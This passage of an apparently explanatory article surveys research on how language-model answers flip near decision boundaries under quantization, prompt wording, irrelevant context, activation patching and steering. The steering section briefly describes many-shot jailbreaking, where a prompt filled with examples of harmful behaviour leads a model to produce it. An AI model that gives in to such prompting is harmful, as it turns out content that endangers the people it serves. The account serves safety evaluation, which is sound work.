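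The accounts agree that the answers that flip tend to be those with smaller margins before compression. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* reports that, in pairs of one choice that flipped and one that did not, the flipped choice had the smaller margin 98.7% of the time for one model and 93.9% for the other. The figure was 92.7% for Shewale and colleagues' reward models on RewardBench and 91% for Laya at 4 bits.

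### When a changed answer is a worse one

Many flips are harmless because both answers are equally good. Reward models can pick the best of many attempts at a problem. Shewale and colleagues gave the original and compressed versions of the 1-billion-parameter Llama reward model the same 64 solutions to each of 1,000 maths problems. The two versions picked different solutions for 50.3% of the problems, although their accuracy on RewardBench was almost identical. In 90.7% of those cases, both solutions ended in the same answer, and the final answer changed for only 4.5% of the problems. Almost a third of the different picks were between solutions tied exactly for the top score.

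High disagreement is expected here because several of the 64 attempts are likely to be good, and the top scores are close together. Excluding exact ties, the selected solution changed for 14.6% to 65.7% of the problems across six combinations of model and method, and the final answer changed for 2.6% to 9.6%. For the Llama model, the original version's selections were correct slightly more often, by 0.8 points, but the uncertainty range was −0.1 to 1.7. An operator who only needs the final answer can ignore most of these flips, but they would change the training text for one who uses the selected solutions to train another model.

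Flips become harmful when a wrong option scores almost as high as the right one. In a harder test, Shewale and colleagues used 1,260 maths problems, each with one correct solution and three wrong ones that another model had written to be persuasive. They compressed four reward models from one family by plain rounding. Across the four models, 146 choices changed from right to wrong and 54 from wrong to right. The smallest model picked a wrong solution for 5.9% of the problems before compression and 10.5% after.

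The harm depended on the combination of model and method, and on how persuasive the candidate solutions were. On persuasive candidates, NF4, a different 4-bit format, also made that family easier to fool, with 73 harmful flips and 35 helpful ones. It made a second family harder to fool, with 13 harmful flips and 41 helpful ones. On ordinary candidates, with 16 per problem, NF4 caused 104 harmful and 80 helpful flips in the first family, a difference that chance could explain.

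Some changed answers do harm that accuracy doesn't measure. In *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 compressed models on 13 social bias benchmarks. Up to 21% of responses changed between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same. Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. Someone who receives a newly biased response isn't helped by another person's response becoming unbiased.

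A high flip rate can be a sign of general damage that shows up in longer texts. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade written answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations. Compressed models with many flips on multiple-choice tests scored significantly worse on MT-Bench, even though their accuracy on the multiple-choice tests had held up. The set is small and the grader was itself a language model, but the result fits how models generate text, since each changed token can alter the text that follows.

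Compression does flip some answers from wrong to right, but these flips are weak evidence that it has improved a model. Clef-flash in the Q4_K_M format gained 1.26 points on ContractNLI, a test of reading contracts, and the 95% interval for the gain was entirely above zero. It was the only such gain among 96 combinations of task, model and format. If compression had no effect on accuracy, about two of the 96 intervals would be above zero by chance.

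## How do wording and irrelevant text change answers?

Rewording a question or putting other text in front of it changes the model's input, whereas compression changes the model itself. In both cases, the answer flips only if a rival option gains more than the margin, but changes to the input often shift the probabilities much more than rounding does. Some of these shifts push the answers to every question towards the same label, while others help the model on some questions and hurt it on others.

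### The score a label has before the question

People often use a language model as a classifier by writing a few labeled examples into the prompt and adding the new item at the end. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied this method with GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use*. In one prompt, the model had to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". When the researchers replaced the review with "N/A", which gives no reason to choose either label, the model still gave "Positive" 61.8% of the probability.

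That is a bias of ln(0.618 / 0.382), or 0.48 logits, toward "Positive". If the bias is the same for every review, a review with a 58% probability of "Positive" falls below the 61.8% the model assigns with no review at all, yet greedy decoding still labels it "Positive".

Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by that label's probability for the content-free input, then picks the label with the larger result. For the review at 58%, this gives 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 for "Positive" and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10 for "Negative", so the label changes. A review at 70% keeps its label, with 1.13 for "Positive" and 0.79 for "Negative". With two labels, the correction is equivalent to subtracting 0.48 from every signed margin, or moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.618. Only reviews whose "Positive" probability is between those two thresholds change label, all from "Positive"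 to "Negative".

In the earlier hypothetical test, a constant shift of 0.48 logits flips 4.8% of the answers if the signed margins have a standard deviation of 4 logits, and 18% if the standard deviation is 1. On another sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave many negative reviews a probability above one half for "Positive", but a threshold of 0.68 would have classified 94% of reviews correctly. The model had ranked the reviews well, and most of the errors came from setting the boundary at one half.

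Zhao and colleagues traced the head start to three features of the label words and the prompt:

- GPT-3 tended to repeat labels that were frequent among the examples.
- It gave extra weight to the latest ones. After three positive examples and a final negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of reviews "Negative". Reversing the order of two examples lowered the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter version from 88.5% to 51.3%, which is close to guessing.
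- It chose common words more often than rare ones. On a test with equal numbers of items from 14 topics, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Calibration helped most where the head start toward one answer had lowered accuracy the most. With four examples in the prompt, it raised the small model's average accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%. The largest GPT-3 was already at 93.6% on the same task and gained less than a percentage point. On a few tasks, accuracy fell slightly.

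The method relies on an input that favours no label, which can be hard to find. In one test on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the dummy input and 79.4% with "the man." *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a failure on a task where the model must judge whether a sentence answers a question. The dummy input replaces both the question and the sentence with "N/A". Because the two strings match, the model leans towards "yes". Calibration then corrects for a bias that is absent on real items, which moves the boundary in the wrong direction.

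### "Yes" as a word, a position and a verdict

When a model says "yes" too often to yes/no questions, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the word itself, its place as the first option printed, or a tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes. Huang's 2026 preprint, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates these causes in ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Different reasoning settings brought the total to 23 configurations, which answered questions about 20 moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials.

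The basic comparison uses two questions that should have opposite answers, such as whether the model approves of an action and whether it opposes it. Let p₊ be the probability of endorsing the action when "yes" endorses it, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull towards "yes" = p₊ − p₋

Suppose a model says "yes" to "Do you approve?" 70% of the time and "yes" to "Do you oppose?" 60% of the time, so it endorses the action with probability 0.70 on the first question and 0.40 on the second. On a scale from −1 to +1, its stance is +0.10, slightly in favour, and its pull towards "yes" is +0.30. A model with no such pull would say "no" to the second question as often as "yes" to the first.

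Repeating both questions with "no" printed first separates the bias towards a word from the bias towards a position, because only the position bias changes sign. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest total bias, −0.91 with "yes" printed first, so it answered "no" to nearly everything. Its bias towards the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and its bias towards the option printed last accounted for −0.21. With "no" printed first, the position bias favours "yes" instead, and the total shrinks to −0.49. Huang flags this model's values because its replies yielded fewer complete sets of answers than planned.

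These comparisons can't separate a bias towards the word "yes" from a bias towards affirming, because the two always go together in a yes/no question. Huang therefore had the models answer with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which letter stood for the affirmative answer, which option came first and whether the question asked about approval or opposition. Any bias that remains after averaging over these variations is towards affirming what the question proposes.

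Sonnet 4.5 had almost no pull towards the affirmative verdict (+0.04). GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed the reverse pattern. Its pull on the yes/no questions was only −0.08, within the range of chance, but its pull towards the affirmative verdict was +0.42. This second pull also appeared with other pairs of labels, such as 1 and 2. In the yes/no format, an opposite pull away from the word "yes" could cancel it. An evaluator who asked each question in both directions would rate Luna among the least biased models in the study, although it had the largest bias towards the affirmative verdict.

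The models' opinions were much steadier than their yes/no answers. As a reference, Huang asked each model to rate how acceptable the action and its alternative were, using 24 combinations of scale, wording and direction, and took the difference between the two ratings as the model's graded stance. On a scale from −1 to +1, this stance typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent forms, far less than the largest pull in the yes/no answers. When the models stated their decisions in free text and another model classified the text, the results had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings.

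Whether the pull reverses an answer depends on how close the dilemma is to a tie for that model. Huang describes this with the logistic curve,

p₊ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + m) / s)) and p₋ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − m) / s))

where θ is the graded stance, m is the shift that the question's form causes, and s sets how gradually the answer changes as θ passes through zero. With m and s both at 0.2, a dilemma at θ = 0 has endorsement probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 in the two forms. At θ = 0.8 they are 0.99 and 0.95. The form shifts both dilemmas equally, but only the first answer usually reverses.

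A small average pull can therefore mean that wording hardly affects the model, or that the test contained few dilemmas near a tie. For GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning, 17 of the 18 dilemmas were near a tie, yet the word and its position caused almost no shift, though the model did lean towards affirming. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small average pull from the word and its position, but only three dilemmas were near a tie, and the fitted curve indicated two large shifts in opposite directions. These estimates rest on 18 well-known dilemmas, so they might differ for questions that weren't in the models' training data.

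Longer reasoning reduced some pulls but not others. In one of the Claude models, the maximum reasoning setting almost removed the effect of position, but the effect of the word remained. Luna's yes/no pull stayed near −0.08 at every setting, while its pull towards affirming fell from +0.42 to +0.22.

### Maps of the boundary

A head start moves the whole boundary without changing its shape. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover mapped the shape of such boundaries in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2024). Each item in their task was a pair of numbers, which can be plotted as a point, with the label "Foo" or "Bar". The prompt contained up to 256 labelled pairs. They then asked models to label every point on a 50 by 50 grid, which took 2,500 queries per map, and coloured each point by the answer. For open models they compared the logits of the two labels,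 and for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo they used the generated token.

In the simplest task, a straight line separates the two labels, and standard classifiers given the same examples draw a smooth boundary. The language models produced ragged boundaries, with isolated patches of one label inside the other's region. Larger models were more accurate, but their boundaries weren't clearly smoother, and GPT-4o also produced patches. Adding examples raised accuracy on test points but left the boundaries fragmented.

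The maps also changed with details that should not matter. Shuffling the same 32 examples moved the boundary of Llama 3 8B, and swapping the names "Foo" and "Bar" changed which points received which class. Storing each of Llama 2 7B's weights in 4 bits instead of 8 changed labels mainly where both classes had probabilities near one half.

Patches lengthen the boundary. If a single line divides the map, a small change in the input can flip the answer only at points close to that line. Scattered patches put many more points close to an edge, including points far from where the boundary should be. A test that samples a hundred points can miss most of these patches and still show high accuracy.

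Part of the raggedness may come from how the task is written. The points 39 and 40 are neighbours on the map but share no digit, so they can look quite different to a model that reads text. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover repeated the experiment with six text-classification tasks and again found irregular maps, but they first reduced each text to two coordinates and gave the model only those, so it was still classifying pairs of numbers.

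The raggedness isn't inherent in transformers, the type of network behind these models, because small ones trained from scratch for this kind of task drew smooth boundaries. Training Llama 3 8B on one task with classes separated by a straight line also smoothed its maps for tasks with curved boundaries and for tasks with three or four classes. Changing only the last layer smoothed the maps less than changing earlier layers.

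These maps cover models released up to 2024, so they are weak evidence about current ones. Liang and colleagues consider two-class maps toy cases. Their own maps cover whole written answers and use their squared measure of closeness to the boundary as the height at each prompt. For example, a contour at height 0.04 joins the prompts where the first answer's log-probability leads by 0.2. Unlike a map of labels, a map with these heights distinguishes a prompt just inside a region from one deep within it.

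### Irrelevant text in front of the question

Text unrelated to a question should not change the answer. Models often receive such text, because search results, program logs and earlier conversation fill much of their input. In the preprint *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless text before each question and compared the results with those for the question alone. The text consisted of random strings of three to eight letters, with common English words removed.

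The experiment tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice tests, SimpleQA asks for short facts, and Humanity's Last Exam contains very difficult questions from many fields. The models ran with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, and wrote an answer with a brief explanation. At temperature 1, each model answered every question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten texts.

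The change on question i is

Δ_i = (share correct with irrelevant text) − (share correct without it)

and two scores summarise these changes:

- Instability is the average of |Δ_i| over all questions, so gains and losses both count.
- Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the tenth of questions with the largest losses.

If accuracy rises by 20 points on one of four questions, falls by 20 on another and stays the same on the other two, average accuracy doesn't change, but the instability, or average size of the changes, is 10 points. Neither score is a flip rate, because a question's accuracy can fall 30 points, from 90% to 60%, while its most frequent answer remains the right one.

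Both scores would be above zero even if the extra text had no effect. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, its accuracy on that question would differ by about 13 percentage points, on average, between two sets of 20 draws. Chance affects the worst tenth even more, because the questions with the unluckiest draws end up there. To estimate how much chance contributed to each score, Zhang and colleagues drew pretend "before" and "after" groups from the answers without extra text, calculated both scores for them, and repeated this 1,000 times. They then subtracted the average of each simulated score from the observed one.

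| Model and benchmark | Change in average accuracy (points) | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Grok 4.20 without reasoning, MMLU-Pro | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

Average accuracy moved by less than one point in 21 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. Grok's accuracy on MMLU-Pro barely changed despite an instability of 5.4 points, because changes in opposite directions offset each other. Much of the highest instability, 13.6 points, came from a real improvement in Gemini's accuracy.

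The largest worst-tail loss, 53.2 points, comes from only 19 questions. In a stricter check, Zhang and colleagues picked the worst questions using half of the answers and measured the loss on the other half. The loss was still large, at 61.7 points, with a 95% interval from 40.0 to 74.8.

Such losses are too large to result from tiny shifts tipping near-ties. For a single question to lose 53.2 points, the log-odds of a correct answer must fall by at least 2.4, and the fall is that small only when the probability drops from about 77% to 23%. By comparison, rounding in the milder 16-bit setups moved margins by about 0.1 logits on average. The model had usually answered the questions in the worst tenth correctly.

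Because the models wrote short explanations, an early word could also influence the rest of the answer. In one example, GPT-5.4 had to calculate 22 / 2 + 9 and began with the wrong answer, 19, both with and without the random text. Without the text, it then worked out 20 and corrected itself, but with the text it wrote that 11 plus 9 is 19. Another model sorted GPT-5.4's new errors on the MMLU-Pro questions where it got noticeably worse, and classified about 62% of them as calculation slips.

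The effect also occurs when models don't write an explanation. Zhang and colleagues tested open models on the older MMLU benchmark by reading the probability of the correct option letter directly, which avoids sampling noise. Adding 1,000 tokens of random text lowered this probability for the chat version of Gemma 4 12B by only 0.1 points on average, but by 40.7 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. The equivalent drop for the version before chat training was 24.5 points, so chat training had raised accuracy but also made the model more sensitive to irrelevant text.

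Even ten tokens of random text measurably affected GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Longer text usually had a larger effect and affected different questions. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens and those caused by 10,000 had a correlation of only 0.08. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail loss from 19.7 to 6.4.

### Which questions change

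Irrelevant text disturbs different questions in different models, which suggests that badly written questions aren't the cause. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Sampling noise can't explain this, because two halves of one model's data gave correlations between 0.60 and 0.87. Irrelevant text was also no more likely to disturb questions that other models rated as ambiguous.

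A model's own uncertainty better predicted how much the extra text changed its accuracy on a question. Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty as s(1 − s), where s is the share of correct answers without the extra text. This value is highest when the model is right half the time. Its rank correlation with the squared change in accuracy was 0.66, but this was inflated because the two calculations shared some answers. When the researchers used separate answers for each, the correlation fell to 0.21. With the limited number of draws, even a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of only about 0.43. Uncertainty did not predict whether accuracy would rise or fall.

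Some correlation would arise even if the text shifted every question's log-odds equally, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability most when it is near one half. But the correlation was also 0.21 for changes in log-odds, and a simulation with equal shifts gave almost none. So uncertain questions were closer to a boundary, and their log-odds also moved further. The simplest noise model omits this second effect because it uses a single σ for all questions.

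Nearness to the boundary therefore only partly explains why answers change, though 0.21 may understate its role. The measure records uncertainty about being correct, which differs from a small margin between the top answers. For example, a model that splits its answers evenly between two wrong options is never right, so it counts as certain, even though a tiny shift could change its most frequent answer.

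### Underspecified prompts

Some of the prompt sensitivity reported in research may come from poor prompts. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) point out in a preprint, *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, that many studies use prompts like those from the early GPT-3 experiments, which show the model a text followed by a word such as "Sentiment:". These prompts don't describe the task or list the allowed labels, so the model may put most of the probability on other continuations and very little on any label.

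To test this, they compared ten minimal prompts with ten that included instructions, for each of three tasks: film reviews (SST2), news topics (AG News) and the exam questions of MMLU. They took the minimal prompts from earlier studies and based the others on related work. Where they found fewer than ten, GPT-4o wrote the rest. They tested three Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each before and after training to follow instructions. The table shows some of the results when they took the label with the highest logit as the model's answer, with the standard deviation across the ten prompts in brackets.

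| Model and task | Accuracy, minimal prompts | Accuracy, prompts with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 43.6% (14.4) | 57.0% (0.6) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MMLU | 51.2% (20.7) | 68.9% (0.7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, SST2 | 84.8% (4.0) | 93.1% (0.5) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SST2 | 82.6% (5.1) | 77.6% (11.9) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AG News | 66.7% (11.0) | 42.9% (7.6) |

On MMLU, instructions removed nearly all of the variation between prompts for Llama 3.1. In other cases they lowered accuracy or made it less stable, so underspecification accounts for only some of the sensitivity. Solved examples helped more consistently. Adding two per class to the minimal prompts raised untuned Llama 3.1's accuracy on MMLU from 43.6% to 60.1% and reduced the standard deviation from 14.4 to 1.6.

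Pecher and colleagues argue that when the labels have very low probabilities, the choice between them is essentially random. Low probabilities alone don't imply this, because the margin depends only on the ratio of the labels' probabilities. The argument also requires this ratio to become unreliable when both labels are unlikely. They found that higher label scores correlated with higher accuracy (up to 0.757), which supports their view but doesn't establish the cause.

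As with compressed models, answers can flip even when accuracy stays the same, so a standard deviation of 0.6 points doesn't show that individual answers were stable. Underspecification can't explain the results for irrelevant text, because Zhang and colleagues explicitly asked for a single option on the multiple-choice tests, and Huang's yes/no questions also specified the allowed answers.

Where underspecification matters, it seems to affect how a model turns its internal computation into a label. Pecher and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the right answer from the models' internal states, and the type of prompt made only a marginal difference to the classifiers' performance. The problems emerged mainly in the final layers. This fits the earlier GPT-3 example, where the model had separated positive from negative reviews but a misplaced threshold produced the errors.

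## How can hard labels mislead experiments on a model's internals?

To find out which internal states cause an answer, researchers change one of them and let the model finish its computation. They can score the edit simply by checking whether the answer flips, but a flip also depends on how close the original probabilities were to the decision boundary. Counting flips can therefore overstate the effect of a weak edit and miss the effect of a strong one.

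### Two ways to change an internal state

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs both prompts and saves the activations, the numbers that each layer computes at each token. The researcher then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activation at one layer and token with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the shift. Repeating this across layers and tokens shows where the model holds the information that distinguishes the prompts.

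If the output does not change, *PatchLens* concludes that the information was elsewhere. A researcher needs the scores to draw that conclusion, because "Rome" can remain the answer after losing most of its lead.

Steering adds a fixed direction to a model's hidden state. To find the direction, researchers often average the hidden states for many prompts of one kind, do the same for many prompts of a contrasting kind, and subtract one average from the other. If v is the original hidden state and d is the direction, the steered state is v + m·d, where m sets the strength.

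### One edit, different scores

For either method, the signed margin is the logit of the answer the researcher wants to produce minus the logit of the original answer. The margin starts below zero, and with two options the answer flips when the edit raises it above zero.

| Starting margin | Edit | New margin | Probability of the wanted answer | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | 47.5% to 52.5% | Yes |
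| −5 | +3 | −2 | 0.7% to 11.9% | No |
| −1.5 | Component A, +1 | −0.5 | 18.2% to 37.8% | No |
| −1.5 | Component B, +1 | −0.5 | 18.2% to 37.8% | No |
| −1.5 | A and B, +2 | +0.5 | 18.2% to 62.2% | Yes |

The 3-logit edit is fifteen times as strong as the 0.2-logit edit, but only the weaker one flips its item, so ranking the edits by flips would put them in the wrong order.

Neither component A nor component B changes the answer alone, but together they flip it. Judged by the answers, they seem to work only in combination, although their effects on the logit add. If the item had started at a logit of −0.5, either component would have flipped the answer and adding the other would have changed nothing, so they would have looked like substitutes. Probabilities also distort the result, though less. Each component adds 19.5 percentage points alone, but together they add 44.0, which is more than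 the sum.

Scoring by flips can also mislead automated searches for circuits, the groups of components that produce a behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search method called ACDC, which goes through a model's internal connections and removes those with little effect on a chosen score. Suppose the original answer leads by 1.5 logits and two connections contribute 1 logit each. Removing the first leaves a lead of 0.5, so the answer stays the same and a search based on flips discards that connection. Removing the second then flips the answer, so the search keeps it. If the search had started with the second connection, it would have kept the first instead. The survey lists sensitivity to the order of removal among ACDC's weaknesses.

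A faster method, edge attribution patching, can't use flips at all. It estimates the effect of every connection from two ordinary runs and one calculation of the score's slope:

estimated effect ≈ (slope of the score) × (difference between the two runs' activations)

A score that counts flips is flat everywhere except at the decision boundary, where it jumps. Its slope is zero for nearly every item, so a method that uses this slope to estimate each connection's importance would rate every connection as unimportant.

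### What the continuous scores hide

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) compares a continuous score with the share of predictions that flip, using a task about names. After text such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Ann". On average, the right name led the other by about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1. The continuous score is the share of this lead that a patch removes. A patch that cuts the lead from 3.5 to 0.7 scores 80% but doesn't flip the answer, which changes only when the score passes 100%. The paper treats this score as a better measure of a patch's success than the share of flipped predictions.

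Probability is also continuous, but because of the logistic curve, the same change in logits can change a probability by different amounts depending on its starting value. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a component that adds 2 logits, which can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

Scoring by probability rather than logit difference can change where researchers locate a fact. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched GPT-2 XL while it recalled facts, and expressed the importance of the last token of the subject's name as a ratio. When the corrupted prompt named a different subject, the ratio was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. When random noise corrupted the subject's name instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

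Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. If the right answer already has a margin of −5 logits, a component that lowers the margin by one more logit reduces the answer's probability only from 0.7% to 0.2%. Measuring the logit difference would show the full one-logit drop.

Logit difference can also mislead, because it can rise when the wrong answer's logit falls and the right answer's stays the same. If a patch lowers the logit of "Rome" by 3 and leaves that of "Paris" unchanged, the difference moves 3 logits towards "Paris", but the model may now answer "London". Checking the probability of "Paris" or the answer itself would reveal this.

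Researchers often rescale the logit difference so that 0 means no effect and 1 means that the patched run matches the run that supplied the activation:

recovery = (patched margin − original margin) / (source margin − original margin)

*A Implies B* (2024), a study of logical reasoning, uses a scale of this kind and sets its end points by averaging the logit differences over all prompts. Barez and colleagues instead calculate a recovery ratio for each pair of prompts and then average the ratios, which gives near-ties a large influence. Suppose a patch moves one item by 3 logits out of a possible 10 and another by 0.2 out of a possible 0.2. The average of the two ratios is 65%, but the patch has recovered only 3.2 of 10.2 logits, or 31%.

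Flips are useful for confirming a finding. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends continuous scores for exploring a model but describes accuracy as a good fit for confirmation, since the model's correctness is often what matters. For example, an engineer who wants to stop a model from giving a particular answer needs to know whether an edit stops it. However, the number of answers stopped doesn't measure the edit's strength.

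### Why steering seems to work suddenly

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) introduced their theory in the preprint *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, where they measured how steering combines with examples in the prompt. They asked chat models yes-or-no questions about whether they would say particular statements. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fitted a persona, such as a narcissist. The answer that fitted the persona was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a general bias towards one word could not be mistaken for the persona. For each combination of steering strength and number of examples, they sampled 100 prompts and averaged the probability of the answer that fitted the persona.

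Their formula for the log-odds of that answer is

log-odds = a·m + b + γ × N^(1 − α)

where m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The constant b is the starting log-odds, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ and α describe how the evidence from examples builds up. When α is between 0 and 1, each extra example adds less than the one before.

Suppose b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that N examples add √N to the log-odds. The table compares no steering with steering that adds 2 logits.

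| Examples | Log-odds, no steering | Probability | Log-odds, steered | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | −2 | 12% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | +2 | 88% |
| 36 | +2 | 88% | +4 | 98% |
| 64 | +4 | 98% | +6 | 99.8% |

Steering adds 2 logits to the log-odds in every row. With no examples, greedy decoding picks the ordinary answer with or without steering, so steering seems useless. With nine examples, steering moves the log-odds from −1 to +1, which changes the answer, so steering seems decisive. With 36 examples, the prompt alone has already changed the answer, so steering seems useless again.

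Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona takes over:

N* = (−(a·m + b) / γ)^(1 / (1 − α))

In the example, this is 16 without steering and 4 with it. Bigelow and colleagues present the formula as a way to predict many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a prompt with examples of harmful behaviour until the model produces it too. A safety test that stops at ten examples could detect almost no harmful behaviour in a model that changes at sixteen.

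For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities and at 0.97 with the measured crossover points. The fit was similar for a 70-billion-parameter version and for two models from other families, though the correlation for crossover points fell to 0.91 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Each test fitted the constants on some steering strengths and checked the predictions on others for the same persona, so the results do not show that constants from one persona would work for another.

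The formula also fails when steering is strong. For three personas, it held for strengths between about −3 and 3, and for the other two between −1.5 and 1.5. Beyond those limits, the models' probabilities moved towards one half, even after many examples. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and in phi-4-mini it had no clear effect.

Bigelow and colleagues interpret the sum in Bayesian terms. In their account, steering changes the model's prior belief in a persona, and examples supply evidence. The results support the sum more strongly than they support this interpretation, because any mechanism that adds two contributions to a margin would produce the same curves.

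### How far can an internal state move?

Patching and steering apply a chosen change and measure its effect. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, work in the other direction and estimate how large a change the last hidden state can absorb. Their Token Constraint Bound is

δ = ε / ‖J‖

J is a table of slopes that give how fast each token's probability changes with each number in the hidden state, and ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable change in the list of probabilities, measured as a straight-line distance. If the slopes stayed constant, any change to the hidden state shorter than δ would keep the probabilities within ε of their original values.

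The slopes depend on the probabilities p_i and on the vectors w_i that the last layer uses to score each token:

‖J‖² = Σ p_i² × ‖w_i − μ‖²

where μ is the average of the token vectors, weighted by probability. The bound is small when likely tokens have vectors far from that average, because a small movement of the hidden state then changes their probabilities a lot.

Liu and colleagues describe the bound as a safety margin for the leading token, but the formula limits the change in the probabilities, not the distance to a flip. The two-option case shows the difference. If D is the length of w_yes − w_no, the nearest tie lies at a distance of |m| / D from the hidden state, while the bound works out as ε / (√2 × p(1 − p) × D). With D = 1 and ε = 1, the tolerance used in the experiments, the values are:

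| Probability of "yes" | Actual distance to a tie | Token Constraint Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 71.4 |

At an exact tie, the slightest change can flip the answer, but the bound is still 2.8. A smaller ε would shrink every value in the last column without bringing the first to zero. Liu and colleagues use the bound only for comparisons, where the choice of ε matters less, and with two options the bound does rise with the margin.

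Even the comparison can fail when there are many options. If K tokens are tied and their vectors are equally far from the average, the bound grows with √K. A tie among 200 tokens then has a bound ten times as large as a tie between two, because each probability is so small that it can't change much. Yet a tiny shift could flip the answer in either case.

The experiments, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B, show this pattern. Across 309 varied prompts, the bound tended to be larger when more tokens shared the probability (correlation 0.95) and when the margin between the top two was smaller (correlation −0.40). The bound rose with the margin only on 360 prompts chosen for confident predictions (correlation 0.62).

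Liu and colleagues also moved the vectors of ten competing tokens closer together or further apart while holding the probabilities fixed. The bound changed in the expected direction for 90% of prompts. This confirms that the bound captures information that the probabilities alone do not, but the formula already implies most of that result, and the test did not count how many answers flipped.

Liu and colleagues then rewrote prompts to increase both accuracy and the bound. After small changes to the wording, the lowest accuracy was 65% with these prompts, 40% with prompts chosen by perplexity, and 25% with the originals. On a separate set of ambiguous MMLU questions, rewriting raised the bound from 1,983 to 2,734, but it also raised the average margin from 1.5 to 4.0 logits. The margin is much simpler and might have guided the rewriting just as well, but they did not compare the two.

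A stable answer can also be wrong. On one maths problem, adding the clarification "7 days" to the question reduced accuracy from 100% to 0%, but raised the bound from 8.2 to 47.0 and the margin from 3.25 to 5.23 logits.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Hard labels can create the same illusion across a series of models. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called skills "emergent abilities" if smaller models lack them and larger ones have them. On some tests, accuracy stayed near zero as models grew, then rose steeply. If such jumps are real and unpredictable, a developer can't rule out a dangerous skill in the next model by testing the current one.

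Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. An exact-match test gives credit only if every token is right. If each of L tokens is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of a fully correct answer = p^L

For a ten-token answer, raising the probability p of getting each token right from 0.90 to 0.95 increases exact-match success from 35% to 60%, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls from 1 to 0.5. At p = 0.5, success is about 0.1%, so a model that gets half the tokens right will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions and appear to have no ability.

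Multiple-choice accuracy jumps for a different reason, since a question counts as right once the correct option scores highest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as a smooth hidden score that crosses a threshold. Average accuracy over a test jumps only if many questions cross the threshold at about the same model size. Suppose the mean signed margin in favour of the right answer rises from −1 to +1 logits as models grow. If the margins have a standard deviation of 4 logits, accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, but if the standard deviation is 0.5, it rises from 2% to 98%.

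Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways:

- They had four sizes of GPT-3 multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy on long answers jumped with size, but the number of token edits needed to correct the same outputs fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.
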